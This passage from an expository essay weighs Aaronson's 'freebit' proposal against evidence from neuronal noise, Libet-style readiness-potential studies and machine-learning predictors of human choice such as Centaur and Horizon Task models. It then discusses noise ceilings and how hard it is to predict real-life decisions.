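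Suppose Anna accepts the job if a single freebit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ turns out to be 1, and declines if it is 0. Her probability of accepting is |β|², which could be 10% or 90%. A psychologist who knew β could calculate this probability, but nobody can know β. Each freebit can settle a decision this way only once, because amplifying it leaves a record.

Aaronson offers this as a possibility worth investigating, not as an established theory. For it to be true, several facts about physics and the brain must hold:

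- Unrecorded states from the early universe must still exist and must reach people's brains without their surroundings measuring them on the way.
- No law may supply odds for them. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed a law for the initial state of the universe in 1983, and if physicists confirmed one like it, the uncertainty might turn into ordinary probability.
- The brain must amplify these states within the time a person takes to decide, which is usually seconds or days.
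- The amplified states must influence which option the person chooses, and not just details such as the millisecond at which she starts to speak.
- A scan that leaves the person unharmed must miss something that the choice depends on.

A machine that scanned people's brains without harming them and then gave accurate probabilities for their choices would refute the proposal. Evidence that could confirm it is much harder to identify. The lack of such a machine may only mean that brains are hard to scan. A record of someone's choices would not confirm it either, because any finite record is consistent with some set of probabilities.

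### Noise in neurons

Neurons are noisy, mainly because they are warm. Their membranes contain ion channels, proteins that open and close to let charged atoms through. *Stochastically Gating Ion Channels Enable Patterned Spike Firing through Activity-Dependent Modulation* explains that thermal fluctuations can open or close a channel. One channel's effect is usually far too small to matter, but when a neuron is close to firing, a few channels may determine whether it does. O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014), in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, add that this noise can make a neuron fire spontaneously, and that researchers disagree about which type of channel contributes most.

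Recordings of single channels show no pattern in the timing of these switches. According to *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, every attempt to explain the timing by deterministic chaos has failed, and the switching is "purely random". However, the recordings cannot rule out a deterministic cause. A channel is surrounded by a vast number of moving water molecules, and a deterministic process with so many unmeasured causes could pass any test for randomness, just as the doubling map can produce sequences that look like coin tosses.

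Water probably brings quantum uncertainty into the brain. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips estimated in 2012 that the quantum uncertainty in a water molecule's path becomes significant within about one collision. On this view, there is no sharp line between thermal noise and quantum noise, and the brain can be sensitive to quantum events without a special mechanism such as long-lived superpositions in microtubules.

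Networks of neurons then amplify the noise. London, Roth and colleagues recorded from the part of a living rat's cortex that handles whisker signals (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, 2010). They found that one extra spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to.

*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) followed the effect further in a detailed computer model of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex. The model had about 36 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another. The signal often fails. For one type of connection, a spike arriving at a single synapse releases the chemical about half the time in slices of tissue, and perhaps only a tenth of the time in a living animal.

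The team saved the complete state of the model at one moment and restarted it twice from that state, using different random numbers for the noise each time. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed between the two runs by more than half as much as they do between unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the runs were statistically no more alike than unrelated ones. When the team switched the noise off, making the model deterministic, a single added spike still led to completely different activity, and so did a current so small that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

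Such differences can occasionally affect behaviour. Bernardi and Lindner (2017), in *Optimal detection of single-cell stimulation in large random networks*, cite experiments in which stimulating a single cell in the cortex influenced what an awake rat did. They call this "highly surprising". Their model reproduces it only if the neurons that read out the signal slightly favour particular cells, a bias that represents the rats' training.

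Not all of the variability in the brain is noise. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* describes the view that much of it reflects hidden states and uncontrolled conditions, which better measurements could reveal. For example, neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond more consistently when the monkey's eyes move less. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* points out that purely chaotic activity could not represent sensory information reliably, so the brain must also limit chaos. In the model of Nolte and colleagues, signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, briefly overcame the chaos and produced spikes repeatable to within milliseconds.

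Some evidence supports every link from a jostled molecule to a rat's behaviour, although nobody has traced the whole chain in a single decision. The evidence for freebits is much weaker. An obvious place to look for them is the cosmic microwave background, light that has travelled through space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. A typical photon of this light has roughly a fortieth of the energy of ordinary thermal motion in a brain, and skin absorbs it within a fraction of a millimetre, so it could affect a neuron only through a great many molecular collisions.

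Amplification also creates a problem for Aaronson's proposal, which requires freebits to change the odds of a choice and not only its outcome. Suppose Anna's choice depends on a freebit and on a channel that is equally likely to be open or closed. She accepts if the freebit is 1 and the channel is closed, or if the freebit is 0 and the channel is open, and otherwise declines. Flipping the freebit would always change her choice, but her probability of accepting is exactly 50% whichever value the freebit has. In a brain full of ordinary noise, a tiny disturbance may similarly change what happens while barely changing the odds.

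He could answer that the odds of thermal noise also rest on an assumption about the early universe, and that nobody has derived them from a law. But physicists have tested those odds in many experiments. The model of Nolte and colleagues used computer-generated random numbers with fixed odds, and it reproduced activity seen in living animals. Brains may contain a further kind of uncertainty, but we don't need one to explain these results.

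### How exact a copy must be

Aaronson treats how detailed a copy must be as an open scientific question. The detail required depends on what the copy is for. Results from Nolte and colleagues suggest that even two perfect copies of a piece of cortex would soon fire at different times if each had its own noise. No improvement in scanning could make it possible to use one copy to predict the other's spikes a second ahead.

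A choice need not depend on the exact timing of spikes. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because firing rates are less sensitive to small disturbances. If Anna loves the job, every reasonably good copy of her would accept it. If she is torn, the copies might split, and simulating her choice 1,000 times would estimate the share that accept to within about three percentage points. That share is also her probability of accepting, provided that the noise in her brain follows ordinary probabilities and the copy includes everything else that matters. If freebits matter, the share could be badly wrong, and a better scan would not correct it.

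### Weather, a gerbil and a Bayesian

The weather also amplifies tiny disturbances, so if freebits make people unpredictable, they should make storms unpredictable too. Yet nobody thinks a storm has free will. Aaronson replies that unpredictability is only a necessary condition for free will, which may also require intelligence and much else. He uses the word "freedom" for the physical property alone. His reply is consistent, but it means that freebits would explain very little of what distinguishes a person from a storm.

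Another objection concerns a computer program that converses like a person and bases some of its choices on the movements of a gerbil in a box. If gerbils are unpredictable in Knight's sense, so is the whole system. But it would be odd to call the program free because of the gerbil, and unfree if a random number generator replaced the gerbil. Aaronson answers that the program and the gerbil are cleanly separable. An engineer could copy the program exactly and replace the gerbil without affecting the intelligent part. A brain may not have such a clear boundary between its intelligence and its noise.

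This may be true of living tissue, where the same channels carry signals and produce noise, but it is less clearly true of what the tissue does. Nolte and colleagues replaced all the noise in their model with a new set of random numbers, as an engineer might replace the gerbil, and the model still responded reliably, for a short time, to weak signals from the thalamus. The model covers only a small piece of a rat's cortex, but the result is some evidence that the source of the noise doesn't matter.

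Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object to Knightian uncertainty itself. They argue that a rational person can be asked to bet on anything, and that the bets she is willing to take show her probabilities. If she knows nothing about a freebit, she can give each result a probability of 50%. The proposal can still hold even if people can always name a number, because it only requires that no method of choosing the numbers would prove accurate over many predictions. A weather forecaster is accurate in this sense if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain.

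The Bayesian forecaster can reply that she will learn from experience. If Anna accepts 90% of similar offers, the forecaster will soon stop saying 50%. This works if Anna's past choices are a guide to her future ones. Freebits, each of which can be used only once, don't guarantee this. But if long-run frequencies turned out to be stable anyway, the Knightian uncertainty would make no practical difference.

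Finally, a choice that depends on an ancient quantum state seems no more Anna's own than one that depends on a coin toss. Aaronson suggests that if nothing else in the universe records the state of a freebit, one can regard Anna's decision today as fixing what that state was, rather than the reverse. No one could use this to send a message into the past, since the state left no trace before she decided. But the equations fit both descriptions equally well, and no experiment could favour either. Aaronson's description may appeal to someone who already believes that Anna is the source of her choices, but it gives a sceptic no reason to believe that she is.

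### The difference from Penrose's theory

Penrose and Aaronson both connect the brain with unsolved problems in physics, but they disagree about what a computer could do. Penrose holds that human understanding depends on an uncomputable law of collapse, so no program could fully reproduce it. Aaronson's account requires no new law or change to quantum mechanics. In his account, a program given the initial quantum state could calculate the odds of every choice Anna might make. This is consistent with the probabilistic version of the bold physical Church-Turing thesis.

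The predictor lacks data, like a weather forecaster whose measurements are too imprecise. The forecaster can get better instruments, but no instrument can read an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Aaronson's proposal doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic. Even under the deterministic many-worlds interpretation, a predictor inside the world couldn't learn the states of the freebits.

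Aaronson's proposal allows a computer to converse as well as any human, and even be as intelligent as one, but not to be a guaranteed duplicate of a particular person. This makes the proposal more modest than Penrose's and easier to reconcile with known physics. It also explains less, since Aaronson does not offer it as a theory of how consciousness arises.

### A simulated brain in an open environment

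Landgrebe and Smith argue that a prediction might fail even if the predictor had a perfect copy of the brain. They make the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), a paper against the possibility of artificial general intelligence. They are replying to critics who say that a quantum computer could simulate a brain because a brain is a physical system.

They object that simulating a brain requires the equations and initial quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and that nobody can obtain these. They do not claim that the brain's activity is uncomputable, but they add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history and would not predict what happens in an open environment.

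Landgrebe and Smith support this with the idea of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual equals the average over many individuals at one time. People and their surroundings are not ergodic, so data about the past or about other people may be a poor guide to what one person will do. As an example, they give a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average is more than 130 times the starting wealth, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half of one percent left.

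The example shows how badly an average can describe an individual. The process is still easy to simulate, since a few lines of code can compute the exact odds of every outcome for any player. A lack of ergodicity limits what someone can learn from data, but it does not hinder a predictor who already has the rules and the starting state.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that we are far from being able to measure the starting state of a whole brain. But when they require the quantum state of every particle, they assume that decisions depend on that much detail. If decisions depend only on connections between neurons and similar features, a much coarser description would be enough, just as copying a book requires only its letters.

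Their point about the environment is correct for long forecasts. A simulation of Anna's brain alone could not reveal that her sister will phone on Monday and talk her out of taking the job. Aaronson avoids this difficulty by defining the predictor's task as giving the probabilities of a person's responses to sensory input that the predictor also receives. A simulated Anna could then hear the phone call too, and the test would be whether she responded as the real one did. The predictor could also simulate many possible calls and give the probability that Anna accepts the job after each. To combine these into a single forecast for next month, the psychologist would also need to know how likely each call is, which depends on the sister's brain as well as Anna's.

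## How well human choices have been predicted

Nobody has yet scanned a whole brain and used the scan to forecast a decision. Existing predictors use much less information, either a few seconds of brain activity or a record of what someone has just seen and chosen. They usually beat chance by a moderate margin. Nearly all of them predict small, artificial choices, such as when to move a finger or which of two slot machines to play.

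### Brain activity before a movement

In 1983 the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that precedes voluntary movements. When people had not planned the movement, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. The brain therefore seemed to start preparing about 350 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to move.

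Libet concluded that voluntary movements begin unconsciously, but he did not reject free will. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* describes his proposal that a person can still consciously veto the movement. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested a similar idea, using a computer that showed people a stop signal when it detected a readiness potential in real time. People could cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it. An early readiness potential therefore does not guarantee that a movement will follow.

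Libet's team did not predict any movements. The readiness potential is much smaller than the ordinary fluctuations in scalp voltage, so the team averaged about 40 recordings, lined up by the moment of movement. This method leaves out every occasion when the voltage built up and no movement followed, so it does not give a prediction accuracy that can be compared with chance.

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain activity to predict which of two buttons people would press. Fourteen people lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, and pressed the left or right button whenever they liked. A letter on a screen changed every half-second, and they reported which letter had been showing when they decided. The researchers trained a program on some of the presses to match patterns of activity to each button, then used it to predict the others. Based on activity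 in a region at the very front of the brain about seven seconds before the reported decision, the predictions were right about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Blood flow lags a few seconds behind neural activity, so the true lead may have been as long as ten seconds.

An accuracy of 60% suggests that people were leaning slightly towards one button, not that they had already decided. The leaning may reflect their earlier choices. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could predict choices in similar tasks about as accurately using only people's previous button presses.

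In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported more accurate predictions, though made less far ahead. They recorded single neurons in 12 people with epilepsy during a version of Libet's task, using electrodes that doctors had implanted to find the source of the patients' seizures. Many neurons in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, gradually changed their firing rate during the last second and a half before the reported decision. Using 256 of these neurons, a program could distinguish activity 700 milliseconds before the decision from earlier baseline activity more than 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The program used a composite of recordings from several patients.

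A monitor that predicted 80% of movements could still raise many false alarms. Suppose a woman moves once every ten seconds and a monitor checks her neurons every half-second, so it should raise an alarm at one check in 20. If it is right 80% of the time whether or not a movement is coming, it will average 0.8 correct alarms and 3.8 false ones per movement, so fewer than one alarm in five will be correct.

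### The readiness potential as accumulated noise

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the early part of the readiness potential does not come from a decision at all. In their model, a level of activity x changes in each short time step Δt by

(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term kx makes activity leak away, and ξ is a random number whose effect depends on the constant c. The activity usually hovers below a threshold, and the person moves shortly after a random fluctuation carries it across.

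Any single run of this model wanders up and down, but the average of many runs, lined up at the moment they cross the threshold, rises smoothly. This is because the level changes gradually, so it must already have been fairly high shortly before it crossed. Similarly, if someone averages a share's price day by day over the months before its record highs, the average climbs, although nobody decided a month earlier that there would be a record. On this account, the brain commits to moving only at about the time people report the urge to move.

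Schurger and colleagues tested the model by adding clicks at random times to Libet's task and asking people to respond to each click as fast as they could. The model implies that people should respond fastest when the level already happens to be high. Before the fastest responses, the voltage had indeed begun drifting negative before the click. People could not foresee the clicks, so this early drift could not have been preparation to answer them.

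*Probing for intentions* reports that the model accounts for the shape of the readiness potential and for how long people wait before moving, but that researchers still disagree about what the signal means and how it helps to start an action. The study also found that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. *The performance of mind* objects to Libet on different grounds, arguing that his participants had consciously decided to move before the build-up began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. This seems right, because someone who has agreed to flex her wrist a few dozen times has only the timing left to choose, and has no reason to prefer one moment to another.

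The accumulator model weakens the case that the brain makes unconscious decisions long before people are aware of them. It has no bearing on whether decisions are determined, because the fluctuations modeled as random could have deterministic causes.

### Guessing the next key press

People who try to be unpredictable usually fail. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes a simple program he wrote to guess whether a person would next press "f" or "d". A program can do this by counting which key has tended to follow each recent run of presses. His guessed correctly about 70% of the time, mainly because people switch keys too often. He could not beat it even though he knew how it worked. Its guesses were more accurate than the predictions from Soon's brain scans, although the tasks differed.

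The program correctly predicted exactly 50% of one student's choices, and he said he "just used his free will". A student who had memorised enough binary digits of π could have done the same, so the result shows only that the program found no pattern it could use.

### Centaur

Much larger models now predict choices in many kinds of experiment. Researchers usually score them by the probability p they gave to the choice a person made. The score for that choice is −ln p, measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave that choice a probability of 100% scores 0. One that gave each of two options a probability of 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

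In 2025 Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They then trained the model to predict each choice from the text before it, which contained the instructions and what the participant had seen and chosen so far. The experiments included gambles, memory tests and games with slot machines.

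The team tested Centaur on participants whose data it had not seen in training. It scored 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for the individual tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. An average score of s corresponds to an average probability of e<sup>−s</sup>, so Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment, and also did so when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added a third slot machine to a game that usually has two.

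Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur explains nothing, because it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, but Centaur could probably learn to reproduce them if they were in its data. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but not to its forecasts, which can be accurate without explaining anything.

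In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) examined one well-known task in which people make two choices in a row to find a reward. Other language models, given information about the task but not trained on people's choices in it, fitted those choices about as well as Centaur did. Training Centaur on millions of recorded choices may have added little, at least for this task.

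Other critics suspected that Centaur ignores the task and only continues patterns in a person's earlier choices. Two groups found in 2025 that it kept much of its accuracy when they removed most of the information other than those choices, but each looked at only four experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested eight smaller models, trained in the same way as Centaur, on 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models lost only 16% of their advantage over chance. When the researchers also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than chance.

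The models evidently use those details when they have them. The test is a weaker measure of how well a person's earlier choices alone predict later ones, because the models had never trained on such vague text. A model trained only on earlier choices might do considerably better.

### Small models that match a large one

In a study that appeared in August 2026, Oh and Gobet mainly wanted to find out whether a model has to be large to predict choices well. They trained 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Centaur's data and averaged the scores over 38 tasks, weighting each task equally. When they evaluated Centaur itself this way, it scored 0.524.

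Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. Like Centaur's makers, they left the original language model unchanged and trained a small add-on called an adapter. With their largest adapter, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.513, while a 14-billion-parameter model with a medium-sized adapter scored 0.509. Training on human choices made about ten times as much difference as model size did.

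A score of 0.51 nats means that the models assigned an average probability of about 0.6 to the choices people actually made. This is a geometric average, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. For example, a model that assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two actual choices would score 0.51. This differs from predicting 60% of choices correctly, because the option a model rates most likely can be the one chosen even when its probability isn't high, and some tasks have more than two options.

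Scores varied widely between tasks. When people chose between products on the basis of four expert ratings, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.08 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.92 for the choices they made. In one version of a task where people made two choices in a row, it scored 0.53 nats, or a probability of about 0.59. On the 34 tasks where the score for pure guessing can be calculated, the best models closed slightly less than half of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction, while the psychologists' models closed 30% of it.

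Oh and Gobet suggest that their models have come close to a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best accuracy any model could reach on these choices from the information given. Each doubling of the training data also improved the 14-billion-parameter model by less than the previous doubling, with the gain falling from 0.016 nats to 0.008.

They also point out that the limit may come from the training method. All the models were language models of the same basic design and learned to predict the next choice in the same way, so they might all miss the same patterns. The models did not approach a common limit on 18 experiments of kinds they had not seen before. The eight most comparable models scored between 0.79 and 1.03 nats on these, and larger models were clearly better. Only three of the 14 models beat an ordinary language model with no training on human choices. Any ceiling near 0.51 therefore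 applies only to familiar kinds of experiment.

### Exploratory choices in the Horizon Task

Some choices may be hard to predict because people make them partly at random. Someone who always picks the restaurant that has been best so far may never find a better one, so some randomness can be useful. In *Random Exploration is Random* (November 2026), Luo, Xiong and colleagues tested whether such choices are really random or only look random under simple models. They combined data from 1,392 people who had played a game called the Horizon Task.

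In each game, a player has two slot machines that award between 1 and 100 points per play. One averages 4 to 30 points more than the other, but the points from individual plays vary widely. The experimenters dictate the first four plays to control what the player knows about each machine. She then makes either one free choice or six. Trying the machine she knows less about can help her later only if she has six, because what she learns from the first can improve the other five.

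The study covers about 1.27 million plays, but the rules dictated more than half of them. The main analysis uses only the first free choice in each of 169,376 games. At that point, players in short and long games have the same kind of information, and only the number of remaining choices differs.

The standard model of this task gives the probability of choosing the left machine as

1/(1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B)/η)).

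ΔR is how many more points the left machine has given on average so far than the right one. ΔI is 1 if the player has seen less of the left machine, −1 if she has seen less of the right one and 0 if she has seen both equally often, and α measures how much she values the extra information. B is any general preference for one side, and η is called decision noise. If the left machine is ahead by 8 points and the other terms are zero, the player chooses it 88% of the time when η is 4, but only 73% of the time when η is 8.

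As in earlier studies, players with six choices valued information more and had higher decision noise. But "noise" in this model includes every influence that the formula leaves out. Luo and colleagues therefore trained seven kinds of neural network, which can learn far more complicated patterns than the formula can express. If the extra noise in long games came from a complicated rule, the networks should learn it, and their predictions should improve more for long games than for short ones.

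The networks fit the choices better than the standard model. They scored 0.43 to 0.48 nats, compared with 0.54 for the standard model, so they gave the actual choice an average probability of 0.62 to 0.65 instead of 0.58. But exploratory choices remained harder to predict. The table shows how often each kind of model correctly predicted the first free choice.

| Model | Games with one free choice | Games with six free choices |
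|---|---|---|
| Standard model, one fit for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Standard model, fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, players' identities unknown | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Networks, players' identities known | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Networks with information from earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

Without information about who was playing, the networks were barely more accurate than the standard model. When they could learn each person's habits, their accuracy was about 82% for short games and 76% for long ones. Both figures are roughly two points higher than those of the standard model fitted to each person, so the gap between short and long games stayed at about six points.

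Luo and colleagues also tested another explanation, that the gap develops as people gain experience, but they found it already there in people's first games. This is weak evidence, because they kept only about 140 first games, a tenth of the total, for testing. With so few games, a gap of 7.5 points could easily be due to chance. The standard model even did better than the networks on these games.

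Players might also be reacting to earlier games. Networks that carried information from one game to the next did not close the gap either, but they carried over only the four dictated plays of each game, not the player's free choices. They could not have detected, for instance, that a player tended to explore in one game and play safe in the next.

In games with six free choices, players became easier to predict toward the end. This fits the idea that people explore less when they have less time to use what they learn. Players could also become more predictable because they gradually find out which machine pays more and stick with it.

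The study makes it unlikely that exploratory choices are harder to predict because the standard model is too simple. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this, but the discussion is more careful. There, the researchers note that where people were looking, how they were fidgeting, or how alert or bored they were might have affected their choices. The data they used from the original experiments included none of these things. They suggest tracking eye movements, pupil size and heart rate in future.

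### What a noise ceiling measures

Researchers can estimate a noise ceiling by giving many people the same problem. If 70% of them choose gamble A, a predictor that knows only the problem can be right at most 70% of the time, by always guessing A. Its lowest possible average log loss is 0.61 nats, which it gets by giving A a probability of 70%.

Yet Binz and colleagues found that Centaur did much better than the estimated ceiling in both experiments where they could calculate one. It could do this because it also used people's earlier choices. Suppose that everyone who chose gamble A had also taken the riskier option in the previous problem, and nobody else had. A predictor given each person's previous choice would then be right every time. When the researchers made Centaur predict each choice separately, its performance fell to about half of the estimated ceiling.

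A ceiling therefore depends on what the predictor knows. Let C be the choice and X everything the predictor knows. The best average score that any model could reach is the conditional entropy H(C|X), which measures how uncertain the choice remains once X is known. Adding further information Y can never make the best score worse:

H(C|X, Y) ≤ H(C|X).

If the complete state of a person's brain and surroundings determines her choice, and Y includes that state, then her choice is certain given Y and the best possible score is zero. For someone who has only a transcript of the experiment, the best possible score on the same choices can be 0.5 nats.

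A model's score also gives only an upper bound on the best possible score. If a model scores 0.51 on enough new data, the best possible score is about 0.51 or lower, and it could be much lower. When models of very different sizes reach about the same score, that is some evidence of a real limit, but they could all be missing the same pattern. If a player secretly followed the binary digits of π, starting from the millionth, all these networks would predict her choices no better than coin tosses, even though her choices would be determined and a short program could print them.

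Conversely, a player who decided by a truly random quantum event, with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the better machine, would be easy to predict even though nothing determined her choices. Like the readings from the doubling map, a record of choices can fit both a deterministic model and a random one. Experiments such as the Horizon Task measure how predictable people are from particular information, and do not test whether their choices are determined or computable. The unexplained part of people's choices might come from noise in neurons or from causes that nobody recorded.

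### Decisions outside the laboratory

Much less is known about choices that matter to people, and laboratory results may not apply to such choices. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In some trials, the choice could decide which charity would receive $1,000. In others, both charities would receive the same amount regardless of the choice. The usual readiness potential appeared only before the choices that made no difference. Libet's result may therefore have little bearing on decisions that people make for reasons.

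Most data sets also show each person doing only one kind of task. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each do several of 12 tasks, including slot machines, gambles and games about sharing money. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's behaviour in another, which improved predictions slightly. For gambles and similar trade-offs, when the earlier behaviour came from a different category of task, the model gave the actual choice an average probability of about 0.49, compared with 0.45 for Centaur (a loss of 0.72 nats compared with 0.80). The tasks were short and online, with small bonuses, so the study does not show how well such behaviour would predict whether someone will change jobs.

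Asking people what they intend to do helps predict their behavior, but people often fail to act on their intentions. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran reviewed 422 studies and found that intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in what people later did. Many of the studies were about health, such as whether people would exercise or attend a screening appointment.

Large amounts of background data have not worked much better. In a contest that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of 4,242 families would turn out by the time a child was 15. They had thousands of facts about each family, collected from the child's birth to the age of nine. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four facts about each family did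 almost as well. Of the six outcomes, only whether a parent joined a job training programme was much like a decision, and it was among the hardest to predict. That choice would also have depended on events in the six years after the teams' data ended.

Some predictions about important decisions are easy, such as that a particular happily married man will not file for divorce tomorrow. An accuracy of 99.9% on such questions would mean little, because anyone could achieve it by always predicting that nothing will change. A fair test has to compare a predictor with that guess and include people who are undecided. Even estimating a noise ceiling is hard for a decision like Anna's, because only she has her job offer and she will probably decide about it once, whereas thousands of people can face the same two slot machines.
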